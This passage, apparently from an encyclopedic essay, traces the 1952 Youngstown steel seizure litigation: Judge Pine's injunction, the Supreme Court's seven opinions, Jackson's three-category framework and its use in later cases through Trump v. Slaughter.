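Pine had a stronger argument about damages, where he contradicted Holtzoff. A company can recover on the theory of an implied contract only if the government took its property lawfully. The Federal Tort Claims Act, which lets people sue the government for wrongs by its employees, excludes claims over an employee's acts in carrying out a regulation, even an invalid one. If the seizure was illegal, the companies might therefore get nothing, whatever Baldridge had conceded. Pine also refused to give US Steel the limited order it wanted, because forbidding a raise while leaving Sawyer in possession would imply that the seizure might be valid. He offered the company the same injunction as the others, and it accepted.

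On 30 April Pine signed the injunction orders, which covered Sawyer, his officers, agents and employees, and anyone else who knew of the orders and acted in concert with them. The rules required the companies to post security in case the injunction turned out to be wrong, and Pine set it at $100. Baldridge said the damage to the country was incalculable. Pine replied that the defendant was Sawyer, who could not personally suffer any damage. Because the suit named one official, the government's losses in the steel strike were legally irrelevant to the bond. Baldridge asked Pine to suspend the injunction, and Pine refused.

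### The stay and the wage freeze

All nine judges of the federal appeals court in Washington heard the government's request the same day and granted a stay by five votes to four. The stay ran until 4:30 p.m. on 2 May, or longer if anyone had asked the Supreme Court to take the case by then. The four dissenters said that the government had shown nothing to justify the stay. The next day, by the same vote, the court refused the companies' request to make the stay conditional on Sawyer leaving wages unchanged.

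In its opinion of 2 May, the majority relied on *United States v. Russell* (1871), where the Supreme Court had said that an officer may take private property in an extreme emergency if he can prove the emergency and the government pays. The judges thought this raised "at least a serious question" about Pine's ruling. They reasoned that if they left his order in force and he was wrong, the lost steel could not be recovered, whereas a stay would cost the companies only money, which the government had conceded it would have to pay. Pine had just explained why that concession might be worthless. *Russell* also concerned the army's use of steamboats during the Civil War, a quite different situation from a labor dispute in Ohio and Pennsylvania.

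When the government petitioned the Supreme Court on 2 May, the companies had already done so. They had won before Pine, but the stay had restored Sawyer's control of the mills and his power to raise wages. On 3 May the justices agreed to take the case without waiting for the appeals court to decide the appeal, and set argument for 12 May. Justice Harold Burton, joined by Felix Frankfurter, would have let the appeals court rule first because he thought a sound decision mattered more than a quick one. The Court kept Pine's injunction suspended but barred Sawyer from changing any term of employment unless the companies and the union agreed. This arrangement was close to what US Steel had originally asked Pine for.

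The news reached the White House while the companies and the union were meeting there at Truman's invitation. The talks had been moving quickly and might have produced a contract that weekend. Both sides had reason to settle while Sawyer could impose a raise, because the companies would have to pay for it and the union might get less than it wanted. The talks failed after the Court took away that power. The companies could now go on making and selling steel at 1950 wages until the justices ruled, and they had a good chance of winning.

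Baldridge had foreseen this, telling Pine that if the court froze wages, the industry could "sit the situation out indefinitely". The freeze now had the effect Truman had disliked in a Taft-Hartley injunction, but with the government holding the mills.

The justices had good reason for the condition because, as Stephens had said, a raise would be hard to reverse. They also left the two sides free to agree on a raise. It is uncertain how close the two sides were on 3 May, because their talks had broken off in April over a dollar or so a ton in the price of steel, which was for the price office to grant.

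## The Supreme Court's seven opinions

The justices heard argument on 12 and 13 May. John W. Davis, who was 79 and had been the Democratic candidate for president in 1924, spoke for the companies almost without interruption. Philip Perlman, the Solicitor General, argued for the government and faced much closer questioning. Arthur Goldberg spoke for the steelworkers, who preferred seizure to an injunction. The Brotherhood of Locomotive Engineers, whose members had worked on seized railroads since August 1950, also sent a lawyer, who supported the steel companies.

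Perlman argued first that the Court need not reach the Constitution, because the companies could sue for money. If the Court did reach it, he argued, Truman's constitutional powers taken together allowed him to prevent a national catastrophe, and earlier presidents had done the same. He did not claim the powers that come with a declared war. Neither side had a case directly on point. Kauper (1952) observed in *The Steel Seizure Case* that the Court had never squarely faced a president acting without a statute in a domestic, nonmilitary emergency.

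Truman had appointed four of the nine justices, Chief Justice Fred Vinson, Harold Burton, Tom Clark and Sherman Minton, and Franklin Roosevelt had appointed the other five. Minton's former clerk recalled in Hileman, Mikva and colleagues (2008), *Supreme Court Law Clerks' Recollections of October Term 1951*, that Burton and Minton had sat on either side of Truman in the Senate and that he used to call them his two lawyers. On 16 May the justices voted six to three against the seizure, with Burton and Clark in the majority and Stanley Reed joining Vinson and Minton in dissent. Justice Robert Jackson told his clerks, "Well boys, the President got licked," according to an account quoted in Blackman (2014), *From Jackson to Rehnquist to Roberts on Youngstown Sheet & Tube*.

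### Black's argument from lawmaking

The Supreme Court's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952) contains seven opinions. Hugo Black wrote for the Court, each of the other five justices in the majority also wrote an opinion, and Chief Justice Vinson wrote for the dissenters. When the Chief Justice dissents, the longest-serving justice in the majority decides who writes for the Court. That was Black, who chose himself, according to Constituting America, a civic education group. He took 15 minutes to read his opinion aloud on 2 June, Time magazine reported.

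Black first explained why the Court was deciding a constitutional question when Pine had issued only a preliminary injunction. Like Pine, he doubted that the companies could recover damages for an unlawful taking, and added that the harm from government operation of a working business would be hard or impossible to measure.

Justice Black's main argument started from the premise that a president's power to issue an order must come from either an act of Congress or the Constitution. No statute authorized this seizure, and the government admitted that it had not met the conditions of the two laws that allowed some seizures. The government therefore had to rely on the Constitution, and Solicitor General Philip Perlman cited three provisions of Article II: the grant of executive power, the duty to "take Care that the Laws be faithfully executed", and the command of the armed forces.

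Black rejected the military argument because the cases the government cited concerned commanders fighting in a theater of war. Keeping labor disputes from stopping production, he wrote, was "a job for the Nation's lawmakers, not for its military authorities". He also rejected the arguments based on the other two provisions, reasoning that a duty to execute the laws implies that somebody else makes them. The Constitution gives the president only two parts in lawmaking, recommending bills and vetoing them.

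Black argued that the form of Truman's order showed he had made a law. Truman gave reasons for a policy, as Congress does in the preamble to a statute, then set rules of conduct and authorized an official to issue more of them. Congress could have done all of this. Black thought that even if earlier presidents had seized businesses without a statute, Congress could not lose its power that way.

Black mentioned that Congress had refused in 1947 to allow seizures in strikes, but his argument did not depend on this. If seizing a steel mill is lawmaking, a president may not do it even when Congress has never considered the subject. Felix Frankfurter, Jackson, Burton and William O. Douglas joined the opinion, giving it five votes, but Frankfurter added a note that the separation of powers seemed to him "more complicated and flexible" than Black had made it.

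### The other justices in the majority

Douglas reached the same conclusion as Black, but based his argument on the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay for property it takes. Seizing a plant, even for a week, is such a taking, he reasoned. Only Congress can raise revenue, so only Congress can authorize a seizure, or make one lawful afterwards by ratifying it. Douglas accepted that the emergency was serious and that waiting for Congress might reduce production and perhaps lead to deaths. He was more worried that, although Truman was using the power to get workers a raise, a later president could use it to prevent one.

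This argument does not depend on whether an order looks like a statute, but it fits poorly with *Russell*, the steamboat case that the appeals court had relied on. There the Supreme Court had made the government pay for property the army took without statutory authority. In a footnote, Douglas put such military seizures "in a different category" but did not explain why the need for Congress to provide the money no longer mattered in those cases.

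Frankfurter wanted to decide as little as possible. He began with the weakest part of Pine's opinion, the weighing of harms. He thought damage to the public could not justify refusing an injunction here, because a president who claims a disputed power will always say that a great public interest requires it. If that were enough, no court could ever examine the claim. He added that Congress had already weighed seizures against strikes in 1947, and a judge should not weigh them again.

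Frankfurter then took up the earlier seizures, which Black had dismissed. In his view, if presidents follow "a systematic, unbroken, executive practice", with the knowledge of Congress and without challenge, the practice can become a gloss on the words "executive Power" and help to define them. His example was *United States v. Midwest Oil* (1915). Congress had opened public land to buyers, and President Taft withdrew some of it from sale to save the oil. The Court upheld the withdrawal because presidents had made 252 such withdrawals over 80 years.

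Frankfurter counted earlier seizures of private industry to see whether they amounted to an established practice. Lincoln had taken railroads where fighting had already cut off troops on their way to Washington, and Congress ratified the order. Wilson made eleven seizures, all under statutes or claimed statutory authority. Roosevelt made twelve before Congress passed a general seizure law in June 1943, but existing law covered three of them and six more came after the declaration of war in December 1941. That left three comparable cases, all between June and December 1941, and Frankfurter did not think three cases in six months made a practice.

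Frankfurter also listed questions he was not deciding, including what a president could do if Congress had passed no laws on the subject and whether a president could make a short seizure that would end automatically unless Congress approved it. Truman's order had no end date. He could easily have added one, which might have made Frankfurter's vote much harder to predict.

Burton reasoned that Congress had provided the Taft-Hartley procedure for this kind of emergency and had also authorized the mediation that Truman chose instead. Neither included seizure, which Congress had reserved for its own decision, so Truman had "invaded the jurisdiction of Congress". Burton expressly left open what a president could do in the face of "imminent invasion or threatened attack".

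Clark agreed with the result but did not join Black's opinion. He took his rule from *Little v. Barreme* (1804). Congress had allowed the navy to seize American ships sailing to French ports. The president's instructions also covered ships sailing from them, and an officer seized one such ship, the *Flying Fish*. Chief Justice John Marshall thought the president might have had the power to order such seizures if Congress had passed no law on the subject. But because Congress had specified which ships to take, the instructions could not make the seizure lawful.

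Clark applied the same reasoning to steel. He argued that when Congress has laid down procedures for a crisis, the president must follow them, and when it has not, the president's power depends on how grave the crisis is. Clark was sure that the Constitution gives a president "extensive authority in times of grave and imperative national emergency", and he did not care whether people called it inherent, residual or something else. He voted against Truman because the Selective Service Act offered a way to seize plants and the government had made no effort to use it.

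Jackson sorted presidential actions into three categories by what Congress had said about them, and put the steel seizure in the category where a president's power is weakest.

### Vinson's dissent

Vinson thought the majority had ignored the facts. American forces in Korea had suffered more than 108,000 casualties, and Congress had appropriated $130 billion for defense and military aid since the war began. It had also passed a law to hold down prices. In Vinson's view, Truman had a duty to carry out both programs. A strike would have wrecked the defense program, and the price increase the companies wanted would, in Truman's judgment, have wrecked the price controls. Vinson concluded that seizure was the only way to execute all the laws.

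Vinson's second argument was historical. Washington called out the militia against tax resisters in Pennsylvania without waiting for the state government to ask. Lincoln blockaded the South and seized railroads and telegraph lines before Congress acted. Grover Cleveland sent troops into the Pullman railroad strike of 1894 without a statute, and the Court upheld the injunction his lawyers obtained. In June 1941 Roosevelt seized an aircraft plant at Inglewood, California, six months before the country entered the war. Vinson found that Congress and the courts had consistently supported such actions.

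Several of these examples differ greatly from the steel case, because a president who sends troops to enforce a federal law does not take anyone's business. The Inglewood seizure is much more similar, but it is one of the three 1941 seizures that Frankfurter had already counted.

Vinson also quoted the companies' own lawyer. Davis had been Solicitor General when the government argued *Midwest Oil*, and his brief described the president as "the watchful eye, the active hand, the overseeing dynamic force of the United States". The pages Vinson reprinted from it include a passage that helps the companies, in which Davis wrote that the president had no authority to disregard the wishes of Congress once Congress had expressed them.

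Vinson therefore had to show that Congress had not expressed opposition to seizure. The Taft-Hartley Act did not prohibit it, and the companies admitted that the act's emergency procedure was optional. Congress had since allowed defense disputes to go through the Wage Stabilization Board instead. Truman used the board with no objection from the companies, which delayed the strike longer than Taft-Hartley could have. Vinson also argued that Congress could hardly object to seizures in general when it had authorized seizing any plant that failed to fill a government defense order.

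That last argument can also be used against Vinson. If Congress allowed seizure when the government had placed an order and the plant had not filled it, a president who seizes a plant without placing an order has ignored the condition. Vinson argued more convincingly that the choice of the Board was legitimate, but none of the majority denied this. They objected to what Truman did when the Board failed.

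Vinson's best argument was that Truman had only kept things as they were until Congress could act. Truman reported to Congress the morning after the seizure, and on 21 April he wrote again to say that it could reject what he had done. Vinson compared this to a stay, which preserves the situation while a higher court decides. He mocked the alternative as a "messenger-boy concept" of the presidency, in which a president facing disaster can only send Congress a recommendation.

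The comparison works for the first days. But by 2 June Truman had held the mills for eight weeks and Congress had done nothing, so on Vinson's view he could keep them. A stay normally lapses unless a court extends it, whereas this seizure would continue unless Congress passed a law to end it, which would take two-thirds of both houses if a president vetoed it. Truman had promised to accept what Congress decided, but a later president with the same power might not. Frankfurter left open whether a president could order a seizure with an automatic end date, which would address most of Vinson's worry about emergencies without this problem.

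### How much emergency power the Court rejected

The justices' answers to two questions show where they agreed.

| Justice | Did Congress rule seizure out? | Could a president ever seize property in an emergency without a statute? |
|---|---|---|
| Black | Yes, but his argument did not depend on it | No, with cases from a theater of war set aside |
| Douglas | Did not discuss it in his own opinion | No, unless Congress ratified it; military operations set apart |
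| Frankfurter | Yes, in 1947 | Left open |
| Jackson | Yes, through three statutes | Possibly, if Congress had left the subject open |
| Burton | Yes, by reserving the decision to itself | Left open for invasion or threatened attack |
| Clark | Yes, by laying down other procedures | Yes, in a grave enough crisis for which Congress had laid down no procedure |
| Vinson, Reed and Minton (dissenting) | No | Yes, until Congress can act |

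Only Black and Douglas denied more or less completely that a president has emergency power, and *The Supreme Court and Presidential Power*, a later survey, also groups these two separately. Clark and the three dissenters accepted that some emergency power exists, and the remaining three justices did not commit themselves. All six justices in the majority agreed more narrowly that a president may not, on his own authority, take over private industry at home to stop a strike when Congress has dealt with the subject and provided other methods.

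Adler (2002), in *The Steel Seizure Case and Inherent Presidential Power*, reads the ruling more broadly, as a repudiation of any inherent emergency power to seize the mills and a victory for the rule that the president is subject to law. The text supports him. Five justices signed Black's opinion, and the official summary repeats his statement that lawmaking belongs to Congress alone "in both good and bad times". A lower court has to start with that opinion. But Frankfurter and Burton signed it while writing separately that they were not deciding harder cases. If a president had seized a plant the morning after an attack on the United States, only two of the nine justices would have been fairly certain to vote against him, and even they might have treated it as a military matter.

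No justice accepted Baldridge's theory that only elections and impeachment limit a president in an emergency. Vinson wrote that unlimited power was not at issue, because Truman had promised to accept Congress's decision. The dissenters also assumed, without deciding, that a court could give orders to Sawyer and question a president's finding that an emergency existed. Baldridge had denied both in April.

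### Corwin, the steel stocks and Rehnquist

Edward Corwin, the best-known scholar of the presidency at the time, attacked Black's reasoning in a 1953 article subtitled "A Judicial Brick Without Straw". He argued that Black's strict line between making and executing law was arbitrary, invented for this case, and had no basis in history. Presidents had often acted first on subjects that Congress could also regulate. Corwin thought that every justice except Black and Douglas would probably have accepted a temporary emergency power if Truman had not bypassed the Taft-Hartley Act.

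*Midwest Oil* supports Corwin's criticism of Black. When Taft withdrew land that Congress had opened to buyers, he was setting a rule for the public as much as Truman was, and the Court upheld it. Black did not mention the case. His defenders can reply that counting past practice rewards presidents for repeating what they should not have done, which was Pine's point about the stolen wallet, and that a simple rule is harder to evade in a crisis. Those are reasons to prefer Black's rule, but they do not show that it describes how the government had worked. Corwin's criticism weakens the Court's result much less than it weakens Black's opinion, because Burton and Clark reached that result without relying on Black's rule.

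The Independent Institute, a libertarian research organization, instead complains that the justices treated the case as a dispute over which officials had the power to seize the mills and gave private owners no protection against the government itself. This is largely correct. Black wrote that Congress's power to adopt the same policy was "beyond question", so Congress could still have taken the mills. Douglas did rely on the Fifth Amendment, but on the question of who must authorize payment for seized property.

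Other critics have doubted that there was an emergency, arguing that steel users held large stocks and could have withstood a strike for some time. Vinson read the officials' sworn statements as showing "the absence of appreciable inventories of steel" and stressed that the companies had filed nothing to contradict them. He overstated at least one of these statements, since Fowler, who was in charge of allocating materials, had admitted that many manufacturers could keep going for a time.

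The cabinet answered critics by arguing that the type of steel mattered more than the total tonnage. The military used most of the country's super-alloy steel, and ordinary sheet steel could not replace it. This is a good argument for keeping open the mills that made the special steel, but a weaker one for seizing most of the industry, since the military used only a small share of the carbon steel.

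The majority never settled the point because their reasoning did not depend on it. Black considered the size of the emergency irrelevant, and the others thought Congress had already provided for emergencies of this kind. The stocks mattered to Vinson, whose whole argument rested on immediate peril. They would also matter in any future case under Clark's test, which gives a president more power in a graver crisis.

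William Rehnquist, who clerked for Jackson that spring and later became Chief Justice, wrote in a 1986 article quoted by Adler that the result was "contrary to what one would have expected" when the companies sued. The Court had good reasons to avoid the constitutional question, and precedent did not dictate an answer to it. Two Democratic presidents had appointed all the justices, so a tie might have been expected to go to Truman. In a book the following year, Rehnquist concluded that public opinion had turned against the government and had considerable influence on the Court.

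Vinson may have suspected something similar, since he wrote that judges should not be swayed by the "unpleasantness or unpopularity of necessary executive action". But Rehnquist's evidence is mostly that the outcome differed from his prediction, and the prediction depends on the legal question being close. Frankfurter, Burton and Clark did not think it was close after reading what Congress did in 1947. Judges exposed to the same newspapers also disagreed, as the appeals court had when it granted the stay by five votes to four.

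Public opinion is also hard to separate from the legal argument, because Baldridge had hurt the government's case with both the public and the Court. His claims to Pine caused an uproar in the press and then appeared in the companies' Supreme Court filings. Armco Steel Corporation's brief had headings such as "Unlimited Power" and "The Courts cannot review". A justice could be alarmed by those claims without caring what the newspapers thought. To change the result, two of the six would have had to vote the other way, and Truman's appointees, Burton and Clark, are the obvious candidates. Clark's opinion does not look like a concession to public feeling. He defended a broad emergency power when most of the press was attacking it, and he explained how Truman could have seized the mills legally.

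## Jackson's three categories of presidential power

Black wrote the opinion of the Court, but later judges have made more use of Robert Jackson's concurring opinion. The Robert H. Jackson Center's *The Three-Part Framework, Jackson's Youngstown Opinion* reports that courts have cited the concurrence in dozens of cases on executive authority. Jackson had been Franklin Roosevelt's Attorney General, and he admitted at the start of his opinion in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Company v. Sawyer* that advising a president in an anxious time had probably shaped his views more than the usual legal materials had.

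Jackson thought those materials mostly canceled out. Judge Pine, for example, had relied on William Howard Taft's 1916 book to reject undefined presidential powers. Jackson pointed out in a footnote that Taft as president had withdrawn oil lands from sale without a statute, so that "President Taft cancels out Professor Taft". He therefore looked for the answer in the relationship between the president and Congress, and offered a grouping he called "somewhat over-simplified".

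### Authorization, silence and opposition

Jackson's starting point was that a president's powers "are not fixed but fluctuate", depending on what Congress has done. He described three situations:

1. The president acts with the express or implied authorization of Congress. His authority is "at its maximum", because he has all his own powers plus everything Congress can delegate. If a court strikes down such an action, it usually means that the federal government as a whole lacks the power.
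2. Congress has neither granted nor denied the authority. The president then has to rely on whatever powers the Constitution gives him alone. Jackson called this a "zone of twilight", where both branches may hold the authority or nobody is sure which of them does. If Congress does nothing, he may in practice be able to act. Jackson expected these cases to depend on events more than on "abstract theories of law".
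3. The president does something that Congress has opposed, either openly or by implication. His power is then "at its lowest ebb", because he keeps only what the Constitution gives him, minus whatever power Congress has over the subject.

The subtraction matters because the president and Congress share power over many subjects. On those, a president may be able to act while Congress is silent, but he must follow Congress's decision once it makes one. On a few subjects, such as pardons, Congress has no power to subtract, so the president could ignore a law forbidding him to pardon tax evaders. A court can therefore uphold a president who acts against Congress's will only by "disabling the Congress from acting upon the subject", as Jackson put it.

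He then applied the categories to the steel seizure. It did not belong in the first, because the government conceded that no statute authorized it. Jackson thought the concession also meant that the government could not rely on many of its precedents, since the broadest recent statements about presidential power came from cases in which Congress had approved the president's actions. In *United States v. Curtiss-Wright* (1936), for instance, Roosevelt had acted under a congressional resolution when he banned arms sales to two warring South American countries.

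Congress had also passed laws on the subject. Section 18 and the Defense Production Act let the government take plants to meet its own needs, and the Taft-Hartley Act covered strikes that threatened the economy in general. Truman had used none of these laws. Jackson argued that a president who chooses "a different and inconsistent way of his own" cannot say that Congress left him without a law to use, though he did not claim that any of these laws expressly forbade other seizures.

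That left the third category, in which a president acts against the will of Congress. To rule for Truman, the Court would have had to hold that seizing strike-bound industries was "within his domain and beyond control by Congress". The limits Congress had attached to seizure laws since 1916 would then have had no effect, because no president would have needed those laws.

Truman had never claimed a power beyond Congress's control. He had told Congress twice that it could reject the seizure. Vinson treated this as proof that the seizure was safe, but under Jackson's test it undermined Truman's case, because he could then win only if Congress had left the subject open.

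### The three clauses

Perlman had argued that three clauses of Article II gave the president the power to seize the mills. In his brief, he read the clause vesting "the executive Power" in the president as "a grant of all the executive powers of which the Government is capable". Jackson asked why, if so, the framers had bothered to list trifling powers, such as requiring written opinions from the heads of departments. He also doubted that men who had just rebelled against George III wanted an executive modeled on him. In his view, the clause gave the president the powers stated in the rest of the article.

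Jackson spent longest on the president's command of the armed forces. The government argued that because Truman had sent troops to Korea on his own authority, he had "affirmative power" to seize the means of supplying them with steel. Jackson could think of no doctrine "more sinister and alarming", because presidents conduct foreign affairs with little control and, under this theory, could greatly enlarge their power at home by sending soldiers abroad.

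The Constitution also gives Congress the power to raise and support armies, so supplying them is its responsibility. Under the Third Amendment, even in wartime, the government may house soldiers in private homes only as a law prescribes. It would be odd if a president needed a statute to house soldiers in a private home but not to seize the steel industry. Jackson would give a president the widest latitude to use force against the outside world, but not to use his military role against one side in a lawful labor dispute.

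Jackson dealt quickly with the duty to see that the laws are "faithfully executed". He read it alongside the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process. The duty gives the government authority as far as there is law, and the guarantee stops it from going farther. This does not fully answer Vinson, who argued that seizure was the only way to carry out the defense and price-control laws together. Jackson's earlier point, that Congress had already chosen the means for dealing with such a conflict, is a better answer.

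### Weimar and the limits of a court

Jackson also rejected the claim that presidents have an inherent power to meet emergencies. He wrote that the framers knew what emergencies were but expressly provided for them only by allowing the suspension of habeas corpus, a prisoner's right to have a court examine his detention, during rebellion or invasion. He suspected they had foreseen that "emergency powers would tend to kindle emergencies".

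His main example was Germany. The Weimar Constitution, adopted after the First World War, let the president temporarily suspend individual rights without parliament's agreement if public order was seriously endangered. Governments of all kinds used the clause more than 250 times in 13 years. Then Hitler persuaded President Hindenburg to suspend all those rights, and the Nazis never restored them. In France, by contrast, only parliament could grant emergency powers. Britain fought both world wars under powers that Parliament had delegated to ministers it could dismiss. Jackson concluded that emergency powers are compatible with free government only when somebody other than the executive controls them.

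The German case is more complicated than Jackson made it. Article 48 of the Weimar constitution also required the president to withdraw an emergency measure if the Reichstag demanded it. When the Reichstag did so in July 1930, Hindenburg dissolved it, and his government issued a revised version of the decree before a new Reichstag was elected. This makes the example more awkward for Vinson, who thought a seizure was harmless as long as Congress could end it. An American president cannot dissolve Congress, but he can veto a bill that would end a seizure.

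Jackson accepted that the country might need special powers in an emergency. Congress had passed many laws that a president could activate in a war or national emergency, and in 1939 the Attorney General listed 99 of them. People affected by such a law can read what the government may do to them and what rights they have, but those affected by the steel seizure had no such law to consult. Jackson complained that perhaps not even Truman knew the limits of the power he was claiming.

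Jackson had "no illusion" that a ruling could keep power with a Congress that was not "wise and timely in meeting its problems". A president's real power, he wrote, is much greater than his power on paper. He has the public's attention as nobody else does, and as leader of his party he can often win from Congress what he could not command. The power to legislate for emergencies might belong to Congress, "but only Congress itself can prevent power from slipping through its fingers".

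### The Attorney General of 1941

The government's chief precedent was a seizure that Jackson had defended. In June 1941 a strike stopped work at the North American Aviation plant in Inglewood, California, which made military aircraft. On 9 June Roosevelt ordered the army to take over the plant, and soldiers cleared the pickets. Like Truman in 1952, he cited no particular statute.

Jackson told the public that the seizure rested on "the aggregate of the Presidential powers derived from the Constitution itself and from statutes". Congress had directed Roosevelt to equip a larger army and to carry out Lend-Lease, the program of aid to countries fighting the Axis, and he had wide discretion over how to do it. Jackson added that a commander in chief should not let his forces "become paralyzed" for lack of supplies that Congress had paid for. Perlman made a very similar argument in 1952, and Vinson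 quoted Jackson's statement at length in his dissent.

In a footnote, Jackson listed how the North American seizure differed from the steel seizure. North American had direct contracts with the government, and a 1940 law let the president seize plants that refused government orders. The owners all but consented. The strikers had broken their union's agreement, national labor leaders approved of the seizure, and the government regarded the strike as a Communist-led protest against Lend-Lease, "in the nature of an insurrection". The plant also held government-owned machinery and materials, and pickets were using force to keep workers from reaching them. Jackson described the steel dispute, by contrast, as "a loyal, lawful, but regrettable economic disagreement".

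Most of these differences are real, but the one that matters most under Jackson's test is weak. The 1940 law applied to owners who refused orders, and North American's owners had not refused any. Jackson partly conceded this when he wrote that the company might have objected "on technical grounds". He argued more convincingly that even if the seizure were a precedent, "earlier partisan advocacy" should not bind him as a judge.

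Jackson's advice to Roosevelt in 1940 is better evidence that he was consistent, because twelve years before the steel case he was already deciding what a president could do by asking what Congress had said about it. Roosevelt wanted to give Britain some old destroyers and some small torpedo boats, known as mosquito boats, that were still under construction. Jackson told him that he could transfer the destroyers, because Congress allowed the transfer of ships that were not essential to American defense. He said Roosevelt could not transfer the mosquito boats, because Congress had prohibited it. Roosevelt traded the destroyers for air and naval bases and did not transfer the boats.

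### Four later cases

Jackson's former clerk Rehnquist, by then a justice, applied the framework in *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981). To free the American hostages in Iran, President Jimmy Carter had agreed that January to end Americans' lawsuits against Iran, cancel court orders that tied up Iranian property, and send the claims to an international tribunal. Dames & Moore, an engineering firm, said Iran owed it about $3.4 million for work on a planned nuclear power plant and sued to stop the government from carrying out the deal.

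The Court held that a 1977 emergency-powers law authorized the president to cancel the court orders and transfer the property. No statute authorized Ronald Reagan's suspension of the lawsuits in February, but the Court upheld that too. Presidents had long settled Americans' claims against foreign governments, Congress had passed laws to help carry out such settlements, and it had not objected to this one. Rehnquist remarked that presidential actions fall along a spectrum from express authorization to express prohibition, rather than neatly into one of three categories.

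In *Hamdan v. Rumsfeld* (2006), the Court ruled five to three against President George W. Bush, who had set up military commissions to try foreign terrorism suspects, including Salim Hamdan, a Yemeni who had been Osama bin Laden's driver. The Court held that the commissions violated the Geneva Conventions and rules that Congress had set in the code of military justice. Citing Jackson, Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that whatever power Bush might have had on his own, he could not disregard limits that Congress had set under its own war powers. Bush then went to Congress, which authorized new commissions within four months of the ruling.

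*Medellín v. Texas* (2008) depended on a less explicit signal from Congress. In 2004 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had violated the treaty rights of 51 Mexican prisoners by failing to tell them promptly that they could contact their consulate. It said American courts should review their cases, and Bush directed state courts to comply. A Texas court refused to comply in the case of José Medellín, who was on death row.

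The Supreme Court ruled six to three for Texas. The majority held that the international ruling could not become American law without a statute, and Congress had passed none. They reasoned that when the Senate approves a treaty of this kind, it implicitly leaves that step to Congress, so Bush was acting against Congress's will. Texas executed Medellín that August.

In *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015), a president won while acting against the will of Congress. A 2002 law entitled Americans born in Jerusalem to have "Israel" recorded as their birthplace in their passports. The State Department refused to do this for Menachem Zivotofsky because the United States then took no position on who was sovereign over the city, and his parents sued. Justice Anthony Kennedy accepted that the president's power was at its lowest ebb but ruled for him anyway. He wrote that only the president can recognize foreign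 governments and their territory, and that Congress cannot make him contradict his own decision in a passport. Chief Justice John Roberts objected in dissent that the Court had never before accepted a president's direct defiance of an act of Congress in foreign affairs.

### What silence means

The main criticism of Jackson's test is that a court has to decide what Congress wanted, and Congress often has not said. The outcome may then depend on whether judges read its silence as permission or refusal. Harold Koh, a Yale law professor, made this objection to *Dames & Moore* in *Why the President (Almost) Always Wins in Foreign Affairs* (1988). He argued that the Court treated the lack of statutory approval as disapproval in 1952, but that Rehnquist treated it as approval in 1981.

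The Court's rulings in *Youngstown* and *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981) seem inconsistent in how they treat congressional inaction. In both cases, Congress had passed laws on related subjects that did not include the power the president used. After he acted, it held hearings but passed nothing to stop him. The Court counted that inaction in the president's favor in 1981 but gave it no weight in 1952.

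The two rulings are still compatible if courts look mainly at what Congress did before the president acted. The House had voted down a general seizure power before 1952, whereas by 1981 Congress had spent decades helping presidents settle claims. Congress's failure to act afterwards is much weaker evidence, since a president can veto a bill of disapproval and members may prefer to avoid blame.

Congress's rejection of a seizure proposal does not always mean that it opposed seizure. After the North American seizure, the Senate voted to let the president seize plants where a stoppage would hold up defense production, but the House rejected the idea. Some opponents said the law was unnecessary because the president already had the power. Roosevelt seized two more plants before the attack on Pearl Harbor, and the rejection alone does not show whether Congress opposed those seizures or thought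 he could already make them. The 1947 vote is better evidence because Taft had explained why the law left seizure out.

The criticism therefore matters more in some cases than in others. It hardly applies to *Hamdan* or *Zivotofsky*, where Congress had legislated on the point in dispute. It applies more to *Medellín*, because three dissenters thought the treaties already bound American courts, in which case Bush was not opposing Congress at all. It has some force in the steel case, but the majority could rely on the 1947 debates as well as the gaps in the statutes.

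Alternatives to Jackson's test also have problems. Black's rule that a president always needs a statute or a clause of the Constitution spares judges from interpreting Congress's silence, but it is hard to reconcile with *Midwest Oil* or *Dames & Moore*. Vinson stressed that no statute prohibited the seizure, but if only a prohibition counted, presidents could do whatever Congress had not thought to forbid.

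### *Trump v. Slaughter*

In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided in June 2026, the Supreme Court considered a case in which Congress had made its wishes clear. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces competition and consumer-protection laws. Under a 1914 statute, the president may remove its commissioners only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 Donald Trump fired two of them, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without alleging any of these. He told them that keeping them on was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. The Court upheld Slaughter's removal by six votes to three.

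Roberts wrote for the majority that the Constitution gives the executive power to one person, the President, who can use it only through subordinates and cannot be held responsible for those he cannot dismiss. The FTC makes binding rules, decides cases against businesses, and sues on behalf of the United States, and Roberts considered all of these executive powers. In his view, Congress therefore had no more control over the removal of FTC commissioners than over pardons, vetoes or the recognition of foreign governments, for the last of which he cited *Zivotofsky*. Jackson's third category subtracts Congress's powers over a subject from the President's, and on Roberts's reasoning Congress had none over these removals.

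The Court also overruled *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), which had limited Roosevelt's power to remove FTC commissioners. Justice Sonia Sotomayor pointed out in dissent that this was the only example Jackson gave of a president losing because his power was at its lowest ebb. Jackson added in his footnote, however, that presidents kept an exclusive power to remove officials in executive agencies, which the Court had upheld in *Myers v. United States* (1926). He thus accepted that Congress could protect some officials and not others. The Court has now given the president the power to remove most of the officials that Congress had protected.

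The three categories survive, and Roberts cited the steel case as proof that a president is "not all powerful". But his reasoning differs from Jackson's in one respect. Jackson thought the executive power clause referred to the powers listed after it, which do not include removing officials. Roberts found the removal power in the clause itself and in how the First Congress understood it in 1789. This does not mean the clause also lets a president seize steel mills, because controlling subordinates is very different from controlling private companies.

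Jackson warned that courts should examine with caution any claim to a power "so conclusive and preclusive." In *Trump v. United States* (2024), the Court instead used the phrase to describe core presidential powers, and held that former presidents have absolute immunity from prosecution for using them. *Trump v. Slaughter was Trump v. United States Redux* (Blackman, 2025) describes an extended discussion of the phrase at oral argument in Slaughter's case.

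Congress can still prohibit a seizure, and a court can still order an official to end one. But Congress can no longer protect the heads of agencies like the FTC from dismissal if they refuse to do what a president wants. In 1935 the Court thought it "quite evident" that an official cannot be relied on to resist someone who can dismiss him at will. Losing that protection would not have affected Sawyer, because Truman could already dismiss a cabinet secretary.

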